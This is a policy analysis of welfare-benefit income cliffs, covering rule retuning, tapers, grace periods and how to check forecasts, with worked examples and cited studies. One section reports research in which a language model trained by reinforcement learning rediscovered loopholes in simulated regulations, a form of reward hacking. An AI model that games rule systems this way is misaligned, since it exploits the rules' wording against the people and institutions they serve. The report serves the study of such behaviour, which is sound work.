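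If people respond only weakly to a rule, the stable rule and the best rule must be close together. Otherwise an agency can't easily tell how far apart they are. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that an agency can check whether a rule is stable by refitting it once and seeing whether it changes. Confirming that a rule is the best one requires knowing how people would behave under every alternative. A poverty score might stop changing because every family near the line has learned to hide its television, so an agency shouldn't take stability as a sign of success.

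### Retuning on first-year data

The original theory assumes that people respond fully before the next revision. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, allow for slower responses. In one of their models, a fixed share of the remaining response occurs each round. If that share is 40 percent a year, then

behavior this year = 60% of last year's behavior + 40% of the eventual response to this year's rule

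In this illustration, 40 percent of the final effect appears after one year, 64 percent after two, 78 percent after three and 92 percent after five. The 40 percent is assumed, but it is within the range of first-year responses measured in Cyprus and Germany.

Suppose an agency pays a child-care grant like Dana's and budgets $25 million a year for families who cut their earnings to qualify. Each dollar of the grant eventually attracts 2.5 such families, so a $4,000 grant would eventually attract 10,000 of them and cost $40 million a year. The agency doesn't know this, so every year it divides the current number of these families by the size of the grant and treats the ratio as final. It then chooses the grant, to the nearest $100, that would cost $25 million if that ratio held.

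| Year | Grant | Families who have cut earnings | Cost that year | Eventual cost if the grant stayed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 | 4,000 | $16.0 million | $40.0 million |
| 2 | $5,000 | 7,400 | $37.0 million | $62.5 million |
| 3 | $4,100 | 8,540 | $35.0 million | $42.0 million |
| 4 | $3,500 | 8,624 | $30.2 million | $30.6 million |
| 5 | $3,200 | 8,374 | $26.8 million | $25.6 million |
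| 6 | $3,100 | 8,125 | $25.2 million | $24.0 million |

After the first year, the agency thinks it has $9 million to spare and raises the grant. The second-year bill is $12 million over budget, mostly because families are still responding to the original grant. In the third year the agency cuts the grant, yet the number of families rises by more than a thousand. An analyst who compared only the second and third years would conclude that a smaller grant attracts more people.

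The agency gets close to the right grant, about $3,160, by the sixth year. But by then, a parent who turned down a promotion in the second year to keep a $5,000 grant has lost more than a third of it. The agency would also have spent less at first, $73 million instead of $88 million, if it had left the grant at $4,000 for three years.

Instead of waiting, an agency that knew 40 percent of the response occurs in the first year could divide the first-year count of 4,000 families by 0.40, predict a final total of 10,000, and set the right grant in the second year. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) likewise treats the long-run response, rather than the first one observed, as the sensible target. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of how quickly families respond. If 60 percent of the response occurred in the first year, the same 4,000 families would imply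 a final total of 6,667.

Moving the income limit every year would hide even more of the response. At the same adjustment speed of 40 percent a year, 40 percent of the people who would eventually bunch would be at the current limit, 24 percent at last year's and 14 percent at the limit before that. A count at the current limit would show only the first-year response, however many years of data the agency collected.

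Slow responses can also prevent retuning from settling. In another example from Brown and colleagues, the outcome depends equally on this year's rule and last year's outcome. Suppose a one-point change in the rule moves the outcome by 0.6 points in the first year, and each point of change in the outcome adds another 0.6 points the next year. A one-year trial would measure an effect of 0.6, well below the limit of one, but under a fixed rule the effect would eventually reach 1.5 points. If the agency refitted the rule every year, each change would be 20 percent larger than the last.

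When people's responses are mild enough for retraining to settle, theory doesn't generally favor waiting. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining every round reaches a stable result, and they guarantee this within fewer rounds than if the agency waits for behavior to settle before each revision. But waiting can require fewer revisions. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) similarly finds that frequent updates work well when people respond weakly, but infrequent ones can reach the same accuracy with far fewer rule changes. A benefit agency should care about the number of revisions more than a software company might, because claimants have to learn each new version of a rule.

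### Who moves first

The speed of updates also affects whether people respond to the current rule or try to influence the next one. If a legislature changes a limit once a decade, households can treat the limit as given and respond to it. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, show that when the decision-maker updates much faster than people do, it ends up responding to them, and they do best by choosing behavior that will trigger a favorable update. The paper cites ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to react to the shortage, and came back when fares had risen.

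Both sides can gain from this reversal. In one of the models, people can inflate a fact about themselves by up to a fixed amount. If the decision-maker moves first, everyone inflates the fact as much as possible, and the decision-maker gives it less weight. If the decision-maker moves second, people inflate the fact less because they know that more inflation would lower its weight. With a true weight of 1 and a maximum inflation of 2 standard deviations, having people move first raises the average gain in their scores from 0.4 to 0.5 and cuts the decision-maker's avoidable error from 0.40 to 0.25.

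This gain looks fragile, because everyone inflates their score by the same amount and a real agency could subtract that amount from every score. Zrnic and colleagues also study a second model, where subtraction would not work because only unqualified people inflate their scores. They find that both sides again do at least as well when people lead.

But both models treat the population as a single player. A single household has no reason to hold back, because its behavior has no effect on a national formula. Unions, large employers and brokers who file thousands of applications are better able to influence the data, and a fast-reacting rule would give them more reason to try. The theory also assumes a large difference in speed. In the simulations, the faster side made 100 or 200 updates for each one by the slower side. If an agency changes a limit every year and people take three years to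 adjust, the ratio is only three to one.

*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) reaches a less favorable conclusion about fast updates. It models lenders who choose a lenient, moderate or strict standard, and applicants who copy whatever has been working for others. Unqualified applicants can fake their information or improve their finances, which is harder. Faster retraining can make faking prevail among unqualified applicants. Better detection of fakes reduces the burden on honest applicants, and telling rejected applicants how to qualify can lead more of them to improve their finances. Neither model uses data on how real applicants behave, so an agency can't infer from this work that fast updates will reduce gaming.

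### Schedules tested on simulated people

Several research groups have used language models to simulate both the government and the taxpayers. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model chose the hours of 100 simulated workers, whose skills were drawn from US census data. The same model also acted as a planner, revising the tax brackets at the start of each simulated tax year to raise a measure of welfare that favors people with low incomes.

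| Steps in a tax year | Share of the best possible welfare reached |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

The workers took about 120 steps to finish adjusting, so a planner with shorter tax years was judging schedules too early, much like the agency with the child-care grant. But the planner with 8-step years also ran for only 310 steps in total, while the planner with 128-step years ran for 6,000. Each made a few dozen revisions, so the comparison doesn't show what the planner with 8-step years could have achieved in 6,000 steps.

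In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 households for 120 months and compared AI-set tax rates with US federal rates, a standard formula for optimal taxes, and no tax. They measured welfare by multiplying a measure of equality by average wealth. The AI did about as well as the other two tax systems for the first 40 months and better than all the alternatives in the last 40. In a version with the seven US tax brackets, the AI's schedule produced 93 percent more welfare than current federal rates, and a search around that schedule found one that produced 114 percent more.

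These results apply only to the simulations, because the simulated workers' behavior comes from a model and its instructions. Karten and colleagues' workers could change their hours instantly and never gained or lost skills. In one example, the instructions tell a worker that cutting hours has lowered its well-being, so it needs to work more. The 120 steps therefore don't show how long a German cleaner must wait for her employer to find more offices for her to clean.

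A better test compares simulated people with the real people they represent. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked the person and the model the same new questions. Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, the average correlation between the person's answers and the model's was only 0.20. The model's answers were 74.8 percent accurate with the personal information and 73.4 percent accurate without it, while random answers were 62.9 percent accurate.

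The simulated people were also too similar and too rational. Both faults would be serious in a forecast of bunching, because bunching depends on who is close to the threshold and on how many people misunderstand it or can't change their hours. Many real taxpayers stayed just above Pakistan's tax notches, which perfectly rational taxpayers would not have done.

Better models have not removed the problem. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) finds that simulated people can reproduce average effects but reveal little about which individuals differ from the average. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on work, describes a simulation of 8.4 million New Yorkers checked against census and labor statistics, yet recommends such methods mainly for generating and stress-testing hypotheses. An agency could reasonably use simulated claimants to find a mistake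 in a rule's code or a response it hadn't thought of, but it should use data from real people to estimate how much and how quickly claimants respond.

### Closing gaps and following need

One argument for updating rules quickly is that AI may find loopholes faster than legislatures can close them. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real regulations, removing the amendments that had closed known loopholes. The other 40 were 20 invented systems and a fictional-world version of each.

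They then trained a language model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for strategies that scored well under the rules. They never told it to look for loopholes. Whenever a strategy exploited one, the system patched it and training continued. On average, the model rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes that the historical amendments targeted. Four other models trained the same way found 46 to 52 percent.

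Training explains only part of that success. Liu and colleagues covered 54 percent by taking many answers from the original model without further training. The historical loopholes were already public, so the model's original training data may have included some of them. Another language model ran the simulations and judged the matches, although its judgments agreed with those of human reviewers in 93 of 100 cases.

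When Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five of the historical systems, the model kept finding loopholes despite the patches. Many patches addressed the wording of a strategy but left the underlying weakness in place. The highest scores mostly came early, however, so later loopholes were generally worth less, which weakens the case for patching indefinitely. An agency would do better to run such a search before a rule takes effect, have lawyers check the results, and fix the underlying weakness once.

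Rules also go out of date even when nobody exploits them. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) cites a study from Burkina Faso in which a proxy means test at first identified poor households better than their communities did. Its accuracy fell so quickly that the communities did better after one year. How often a score needs refitting may depend on the kind of model that produces it. In simulated university admissions, *Sequential Cohort Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) found that a flexible neural network worked adequately when updated every two or three years but became unreliable when updated too rarely. A simpler statistical rule lost accuracy at several points when updates were skipped.

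Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine outside changes of this kind with the changes that a rule causes:

data = (1 − α) × response to the rule + α × outside conditions

If α is close to 1, most of the data do not depend on the rule, so refitting is unlikely to set off a cycle. The rule can still become outdated if outside conditions change erratically. Lee and Zrnic prove that retraining on the latest data works well when those conditions drift slowly, but poorly when they change abruptly. It therefore makes sense to update the schedule regularly when prices rise steadily, but not to rewrite it because of one strange year of claims.

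### Yearly indexation or discretionary retuning

Yearly indexation raises a limit by a formula, usually in line with prices. Under discretionary retuning, an agency or its software sets a new number based on recent results. The two may change a rule equally often but affect households very differently.

| | Yearly indexation | Discretionary retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the new number | A published index and a formula in law | A judgment about recent data |
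| What a household can predict | The approximate change | Little, unless it can guess the agency's decision |
| Effect of people's responses on the next number | Almost none for a price index | Direct |
| Problem it can fix | Inflation eroding the limit | A limit or benefit set at the wrong level |
| Who makes the choice | The legislature, once | The agency, each time |

A limit that isn't indexed to inflation gets stricter every year that prices rise. Suppose Dana earns $31,000 and gets 3 percent raises that only match inflation. After two raises she earns $32,888, which is over the $32,000 limit, and she loses her $4,000 grant although her pay buys no more than before. To avoid that, she would have to cut her hours, as married women in Japan do when their wages rise but the income walls don't. After five years of 3 percent inflation, the limit would have to be about $37,100 to keep its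 original value.

Indexation creates little of the feedback that misled the agency with the child-care grant, because people bunching below a limit have almost no effect on national prices. But an index based on past prices lags behind a sudden rise, and a national one can miss a jump in local rents. If a cliff was set at the wrong income, indexation also keeps it there in real terms, so somebody still has to review the rule itself.

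Discretionary changes can fix such mistakes, but people need time to respond to them. Ruth could look up her 2027 limit before the year began. If software could lower it in October, she might already have worked enough overtime to exceed it. Japanese employers and workers can plan contract pay around a fixed income wall, but not around one that changes every month.

Frequent changes also make decisions harder to challenge. If an agency refuses Dana in March and hears her appeal in September, it must apply the limit that was in force in March. If the limit changed monthly, the agency would need a record of every version, and Dana would need to know which one applied to her. She would learn little from comparing her case with a neighbor's if they had applied under different versions.

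Better software can't settle the separate question of who should have the authority to change a rule. Raising a limit gives some families more and leaves less for other purposes, so it is a political choice even if a program predicts the effects perfectly. A legislature can delegate part of that choice, for example by letting an agency move a limit within a narrow range. It should then state the agency's goal, because a program set only to meet a budget could do so by excluding people who need help.

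The case for changing rules quickly is strongest when the change doesn't alter what honest people can receive. When the US marketplace made brokers log in more often, customers didn't have to reconsider their work hours or insurance. Agencies should be able to tighten such controls as soon as they find a weakness, provided the new check doesn't block eligible people. They also shouldn't wait for a yearly review to correct errors that wrongly deny benefits.

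A reasonable starting point is to index limits, tapers and benefit amounts every year and review their structure every three to five years. At the illustrative speed of 40 percent a year, the agency would have seen 78 to 92 percent of the response after three to five years. It should wait longer to review where employers are slow to offer new hours or people are still learning the rule. A new limit should normally take effect at the start of a later benefit year, with enough notice for people to change their plans.

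## Softening a threshold and checking the result

An agency that expects people to keep their incomes just below a cliff can change the rule instead of only budgeting for that response. Most remedies spread the loss over a wider range of incomes or a longer time. The choice of remedy determines whether taxpayers or other families pay for it.

### What a taper costs

Suppose 4,000 families under Dana's rules earn between $20,000 and $60,000 a year, with 100 in each $1,000 band. The 1,200 families below the $32,000 cliff each get the full $4,000 child-care grant, at a total cost of $4.8 million. The table compares the cliff with three tapers, before anyone changes their behavior.

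| Rule for the grant | Yearly cost | Families in the taper | Marginal tax rate in the taper | Effect on Dana of a raise from $32,000 to $33,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff at $32,000 | $4.8 million | None | None | Loses $3,100 |
| 20 cents per dollar, $32,000 to $52,000 | $8.8 million | 2,000 | 30% | Gains $700 |
| 20 cents per dollar, $22,000 to $42,000 | $4.8 million | 2,000 | 60% up to $30,000, then 30% | Gains $700 |
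| 40 cents per dollar, $27,000 to $37,000 | $4.8 million | 1,000 | 80% up to $30,000, then 50% | Gains $500 |

All three tapers remove the sudden loss, but the first nearly doubles the cost. The other two cost the same as the cliff because they reduce grants at incomes below $32,000. At $32,000, Dana would get $2,000 instead of $4,000. These tapers also overlap with the taper of her food benefit, so some parents would keep only 20 or 40 cents of an extra dollar.

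With the cliff, a $1,000 raise hurts only the 100 families just below the line. Under the first taper, 2,000 families keep 70 cents of each further dollar instead of 90. With an elasticity of 0.2, they would eventually earn about 4 percent less, or roughly $1,900 for a family on $42,000. Families who had been holding their earnings at $32,000 would earn more. Total earnings could rise or fall, but the pile-up at $32,000 should shrink either way, so a smaller pile-up doesn't prove that the taper increased work.

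### Higher limits or earlier tapers

American reformers disagree about which of these tapers to choose. In a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Bandoch and colleagues oppose raising income limits because it would cost taxpayers more and expose more families to penalties for working or marrying. They would reduce SNAP benefits by a steady 22 to 24 cents for each extra dollar of income, so that benefits reach almost zero before the existing limit. To do this, they would cap or abolish the deductions that now keep benefits high. They also want states to check payroll data more often and to test combined programmes that cost no more than the current ones.

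The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality prefers letting families keep benefits at higher incomes. It recommends raising the SNAP limit above the federal standard, an option that 46 states and territories use. It also proposes ignoring income from publicly funded training, paying part of the EITC in advance, and advising people on how a raise would affect their benefits.

A higher limit helps most if the benefit has shrunk to very little by the time a family reaches it. Otherwise, as Bandoch and colleagues point out, it moves the cliff to a higher income. Their own approach reduces support for poorer families when several benefits overlap. In their example, a whole package of benefits might shrink by 30 cents per dollar earned. Dana's two benefits are worth $7,000, so at that rate they would phase out over $23,333 of earnings. To reach zero at $32,000, they would have to start shrinking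 at about $8,700, and at $20,000 she would have lost $3,400 that she now keeps. A legislature can't combine low marginal rates, unchanged spending and full support for the poorest families.

### Grace periods, averages and second lines

A grace period lets a family keep its benefit for a while after crossing a limit. According to the Georgetown centre, Massachusetts families who qualify for cash assistance get six months in which higher income doesn't end their eligibility, as long as it stays below 200 percent of the FPL. With a similar rule, Dana would be $1,100 worse off in her first year at $33,000, instead of $3,100. The rest of the loss would come in the second year, so a grace period works best for someone whose pay will soon rise past the dominated range. It costs the state $2,000 for each family that crosses the limit.

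Averaging income over a longer time protects people from losing a benefit because of one good month. Bergstrom, Dodds and Rios (2023), in *Welfare Analysis of Changing Notches*, describe a generous version in Bolsa Família, a Brazilian cash programme that supported about 14 million poor households in 2014. For each person, a computer took the lower of last month's labor income and the monthly average over the past year. A street vendor who lives alone and earns 120 reais in ten months of the year and nothing in the other two would average 100 reais a month. That is well over the limit of 70 that applied before June 2014, but she could still qualify under that limit by applying just after an idle month. The formula quickly helps people who have lost their work, whereas a yearly average alone could exclude them for months. It also admits more people and gives applicants a reason to time their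 interviews.

An agency can also set separate entry and exit lines. If families could join Dana's programme below $32,000 and stay until $38,000, she could accept a raise to $33,000 and keep the grant. In the example above, up to 600 more families would keep the grant, at a cost of up to $2.4 million. There would still be a cliff at $38,000, and two families with the same income could receive different amounts. A parent earning $35,000 who had never had the grant could get it by cutting her earnings to just under $32,000 for one year. She would lose about $2,700 after tax but gain $4,000 that year, then keep the grant when her earnings recovered. Forecasters should expect new applicants to bunch at the entry line and existing recipients at the exit line.

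Basing a rule on facts that a third party can verify makes a cliff harder to avoid by misreporting, though it doesn't soften the cliff. Brazil compared its benefit register with records of formal jobs, deaths and car purchases, but much of the economy was informal and left no such records. A cheaper measure is to remind people to report. *Nudging Timely Wage Reporting* (Zhang, Hemmeter and colleagues, 2020) studied an experiment with 50,000 recipients of SSI, the disability and old-age benefit. A letter about their duty to report wages raised the share who reported any earnings and the total they reported, though the effect faded slightly. Accurate reports matter more with a taper than with a cliff, because the amount paid depends on the claimant's exact income.

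### A taper for disability insurance

Social Security Disability Insurance pays Americans whose disabilities prevent them from doing substantial work. After a trial period, beneficiaries lose the entire payment in any month in which they earn more than a limit, which was $1,310 in 2021. *Can changes in disability insurance work incentives influence beneficiary employment?* (Levere, Wittenburg and Jones, 2025) describes a trial with 10,070 volunteers, some of whom were randomly assigned to a taper instead of this cliff. Their payments fell by 50 cents for each dollar they earned above $940 a month.

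For someone with the average benefit of $1,035, the taper ended at $3,010. If she earned $1,600 a month, she had $2,305 in total instead of $1,600. But if she earned $1,100, she had $2,055 instead of $2,135, because the taper began well below the old cliff.

Over the two years after enrollment, the taper group earned an average of $5,028 a year and the comparison group $4,954. The difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the trial was large enough to rule out a change of more than 10 percent. Average benefit payments also hardly changed, though they rose by $3,258 a year among the 290 people whose payments had recently stopped because of their earnings. Economic theory predicts that these people would work less, since they had more money and kept only half of any further earnings, but the group was too small to show whether they did.

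The most encouraging result came from people who had earned a little in the year before the trial. Among them, the taper raised the share earning more than about $15,000 a year by 4.4 percentage points, from 11.6 percent. The result held up after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons they had made.

Several factors probably explain why the overall effect was so small. Only 46 percent of the taper group understood that earning above a certain level would reduce their benefits. About 90 percent of volunteers said a health condition made it difficult to work, and more than half of the comparison group earned nothing. Earlier American studies had also found little bunching below the limit, which suggests that the cliff was not discouraging much work. Removing a cliff might have a larger effect in Austria, where disability pensioners clearly bunch.

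Only 2.4 percent of those invited volunteered, and they had worked more than other beneficiaries, so a taper for everyone would probably raise earnings even less. The trial also could not measure whether a more generous rule would draw new people into the programme.

The taper made wrong payments smaller but much more common. More than one in five people in the taper group received too much at some point, with a median total overpayment of $482. Under the normal rules, only about 1.9 percent of beneficiaries received overpayments between 2010 and 2012, but the median overpayment was over $9,000. Among people whose earnings triggered the taper in 2019, 40 percent received too little at least once. Late reports of earnings were a major cause of wrong payments. The payroll checks that Bandoch and colleagues recommend might prevent many of these errors among employees.

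### Moving the line in Brazil

In June 2014, Brazil raised the income limit for a person living alone from 70 to 77 reais a month and raised the benefit by the same amount. This moved the notch without softening it. Bergstrom and colleagues used the reform to estimate how much recipients valued the extra spending relative to its cost.

The reform took effect everywhere at once, so no region could serve as a comparison. The paper instead compares people reporting incomes near the two limits with people reporting 63 reais or less, whose reports the reform should not have affected. By June 2016, the reform had added about 49,000 households just below the new limit and removed about 27,000 from just below the old one. The paper infers that those 27,000 households raised their reported incomes to just below the new limit, and that the other 22,000 either lowered theirs to that level or joined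 the register for the first time.

A household that jumped down received 77 reais, but the trouble of lowering or misreporting its income might have used up almost all of that gain. At worst, the government's spending on these households was worth nothing to them. The households that moved up had been keeping their reported income down to 70 reais to get the benefit. The new limit relieved them of some of that trouble, which could be worth up to 70 reais, because otherwise they would not have bothered in the first place. This gives two limits on the value of the reform to recipients for each real of net public cost:

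lowest value = 1 − (77 × households that jumped down ÷ net cost) = 0.90

highest value = 1 + (70 × households that moved up ÷ net cost) = 1.12

These results imply a net cost of about 17 million reais a month. The reform was worthwhile if the government would rather give 90 centavos to these households than spend one real on its best alternative. The calculation doesn't require an elasticity or a guess about whether people worked less or misreported their income. It does assume that, without the reform, the number of people near the limits would have kept following its earlier pattern relative to the number with lower incomes. People living alone made up only 6.3 percent of beneficiary households, although the results for couples without children were similar.

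A large pile-up therefore doesn't necessarily mean a programme wastes money. But the study doesn't show whether a taper would have been better than a higher cliff.

### Returning part of a rent increase

Tenants in American public housing usually pay about 30 percent of their income in rent, which acts as a 30 percent tax on extra earnings. *Offsetting the Earnings Disincentive in Public Housing* (Dykstra and Fernández-Guerrico, 2026) studied a programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that returned half of any rent increase caused by higher income. The money went into an account, and tenants could collect it after three years. The housing authority enrolled everyone at two sites automatically, added a small monthly credit for every household, and sent regular balance statements.

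Heads of household at the two sites earned $1,368 a year more than expected from the trend at other sites, an increase of 17 percent. Their benefits fell by $653, leaving them $715 better off. The implied elasticity of about 0.8 is very high for a low-income group. Good communication might explain it, since 92 percent of exit survey respondents could name at least one of the programme's goals.

The main weakness is that the authority did not choose the sites at random. Tenants at the two sites were 11 years younger on average and already earned about $4,800 more, so their earnings might have grown faster even without the programme, though the trends had been similar before it began. Other recent evaluations in subsidized housing found no effect on work. One of them covered a programme in which tenants did not have to report higher earnings for three years. *Reducing Work Disincentives for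 Housing Voucher Recipients* (Riccio, Verma and Deitch, 2019) describes that programme.

Dykstra and Fernández-Guerrico calculate that the Cambridge programme saved the government $3,278 per person over three years, compared with administrative costs of $1,311. The savings include $1,318 in extra rent after subtracting the payments into tenants' accounts. That figure looks too high, because 30% of a $715 increase in annual income is only about $640 in rent over three years, and the average tenant collected $1,360. The $1,318 may include rent increases that would have happened without the programme. With $640 in extra rent and $1,360 paid to tenants, the government roughly breaks even, before counting any extra income or payroll tax. The financial coaching at one site cost another $2,419 per person per year and did not clearly raise earnings.

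The Cambridge result is compatible with the disability trial because the two programmes changed incentives differently. Cambridge tenants kept more of each extra dollar at every income where their rent could rise. The disability taper helped people above the old cliff but imposed a new 50 percent rate on people below it, and many people in that trial could do little work under any rule.

### Checking a forecast

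Suppose the state adopts the first taper in Dana's example, from $32,000 to $52,000. It can check its forecast in six steps.

1. **Record the forecast before launch.** The agency should publish a range for each main result, including the size of the pile-up at $32,000, earnings above that line and the total cost. Otherwise it could later pick out whichever result looks best. Levere and colleagues named four main outcomes in advance. One of them seemed to show a small gain for the whole group, but the gain was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for having tested several outcomes.
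2. **Stagger the start.** The agency could draw lots so that half of its local offices begin early. Bergstrom and colleagues write that a randomly staggered start would have been the ideal way to study the Brazilian reform. It needs many offices, because two unusual ones could distort the result.
3. **Keep a comparison group for long enough.** If the late offices start after one year, the agency can test only a one-year forecast. It should also follow everyone living near each office, including people who had never applied, so that it can see whether the new rule attracts them.
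4. **Plot incomes around the old and new lines.** The plots should separate income that employers report from income that people report themselves. Old lines can matter for years. In 2014, Brazilian incomes still bunched at 60 reais, a limit the government had replaced in 2009.
5. **Audit a random sample.** If auditors check only the cases that software has flagged, they can't learn how often it misses a false claim. They should draw cases without looking at the software's score.
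6. **Count wrongful denials.** The sample must include refused and closed cases as well as approved ones. The agency should also contact people who abandoned an application, since a difficult form can exclude them without any formal refusal.

To see why the last step matters, suppose an agency approves 8,000 claims and refuses 2,000. Auditors check 200 of each and find 10 wrongful approvals and 20 wrongful refusals, which suggests that about 400 approvals and 200 refusals were wrong overall. If a new check halves the wrongful approvals but doubles the wrongful refusals, the total stays at 600, yet an agency that tracked only gaming would report a success.

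For the taper, suppose the agency forecasts that after one year the pile-up at $32,000 will be about half as large in the early offices as in the late ones. It also expects that families who had been limiting their work will work more. The table shows which results would count against the forecast.

| Result in the early offices, compared with the late ones | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The pile-up at $32,000 is just as large | People don't know about the taper, can't change their hours, or had another reason to stop there |
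| The pile-up shrinks, but hours do not rise | People had mostly been changing what they reported |
| A new pile-up appears at $52,000 | People believe that the end of the taper is a cliff, or another rule applies at that income |
| Earnings between $32,000 and $52,000 fall by much more than 4 percent | The agency underestimated the effect of the higher marginal rate |
| Far more families apply than expected | The agency left out people whom the new rule would attract |

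The first result would be the clearest failure, if the pile-up is large enough that chance can't explain the lack of a difference. The agency should then survey families near $32,000. If most of them still expect to lose the whole grant, the agency should explain the new rule before changing it again.
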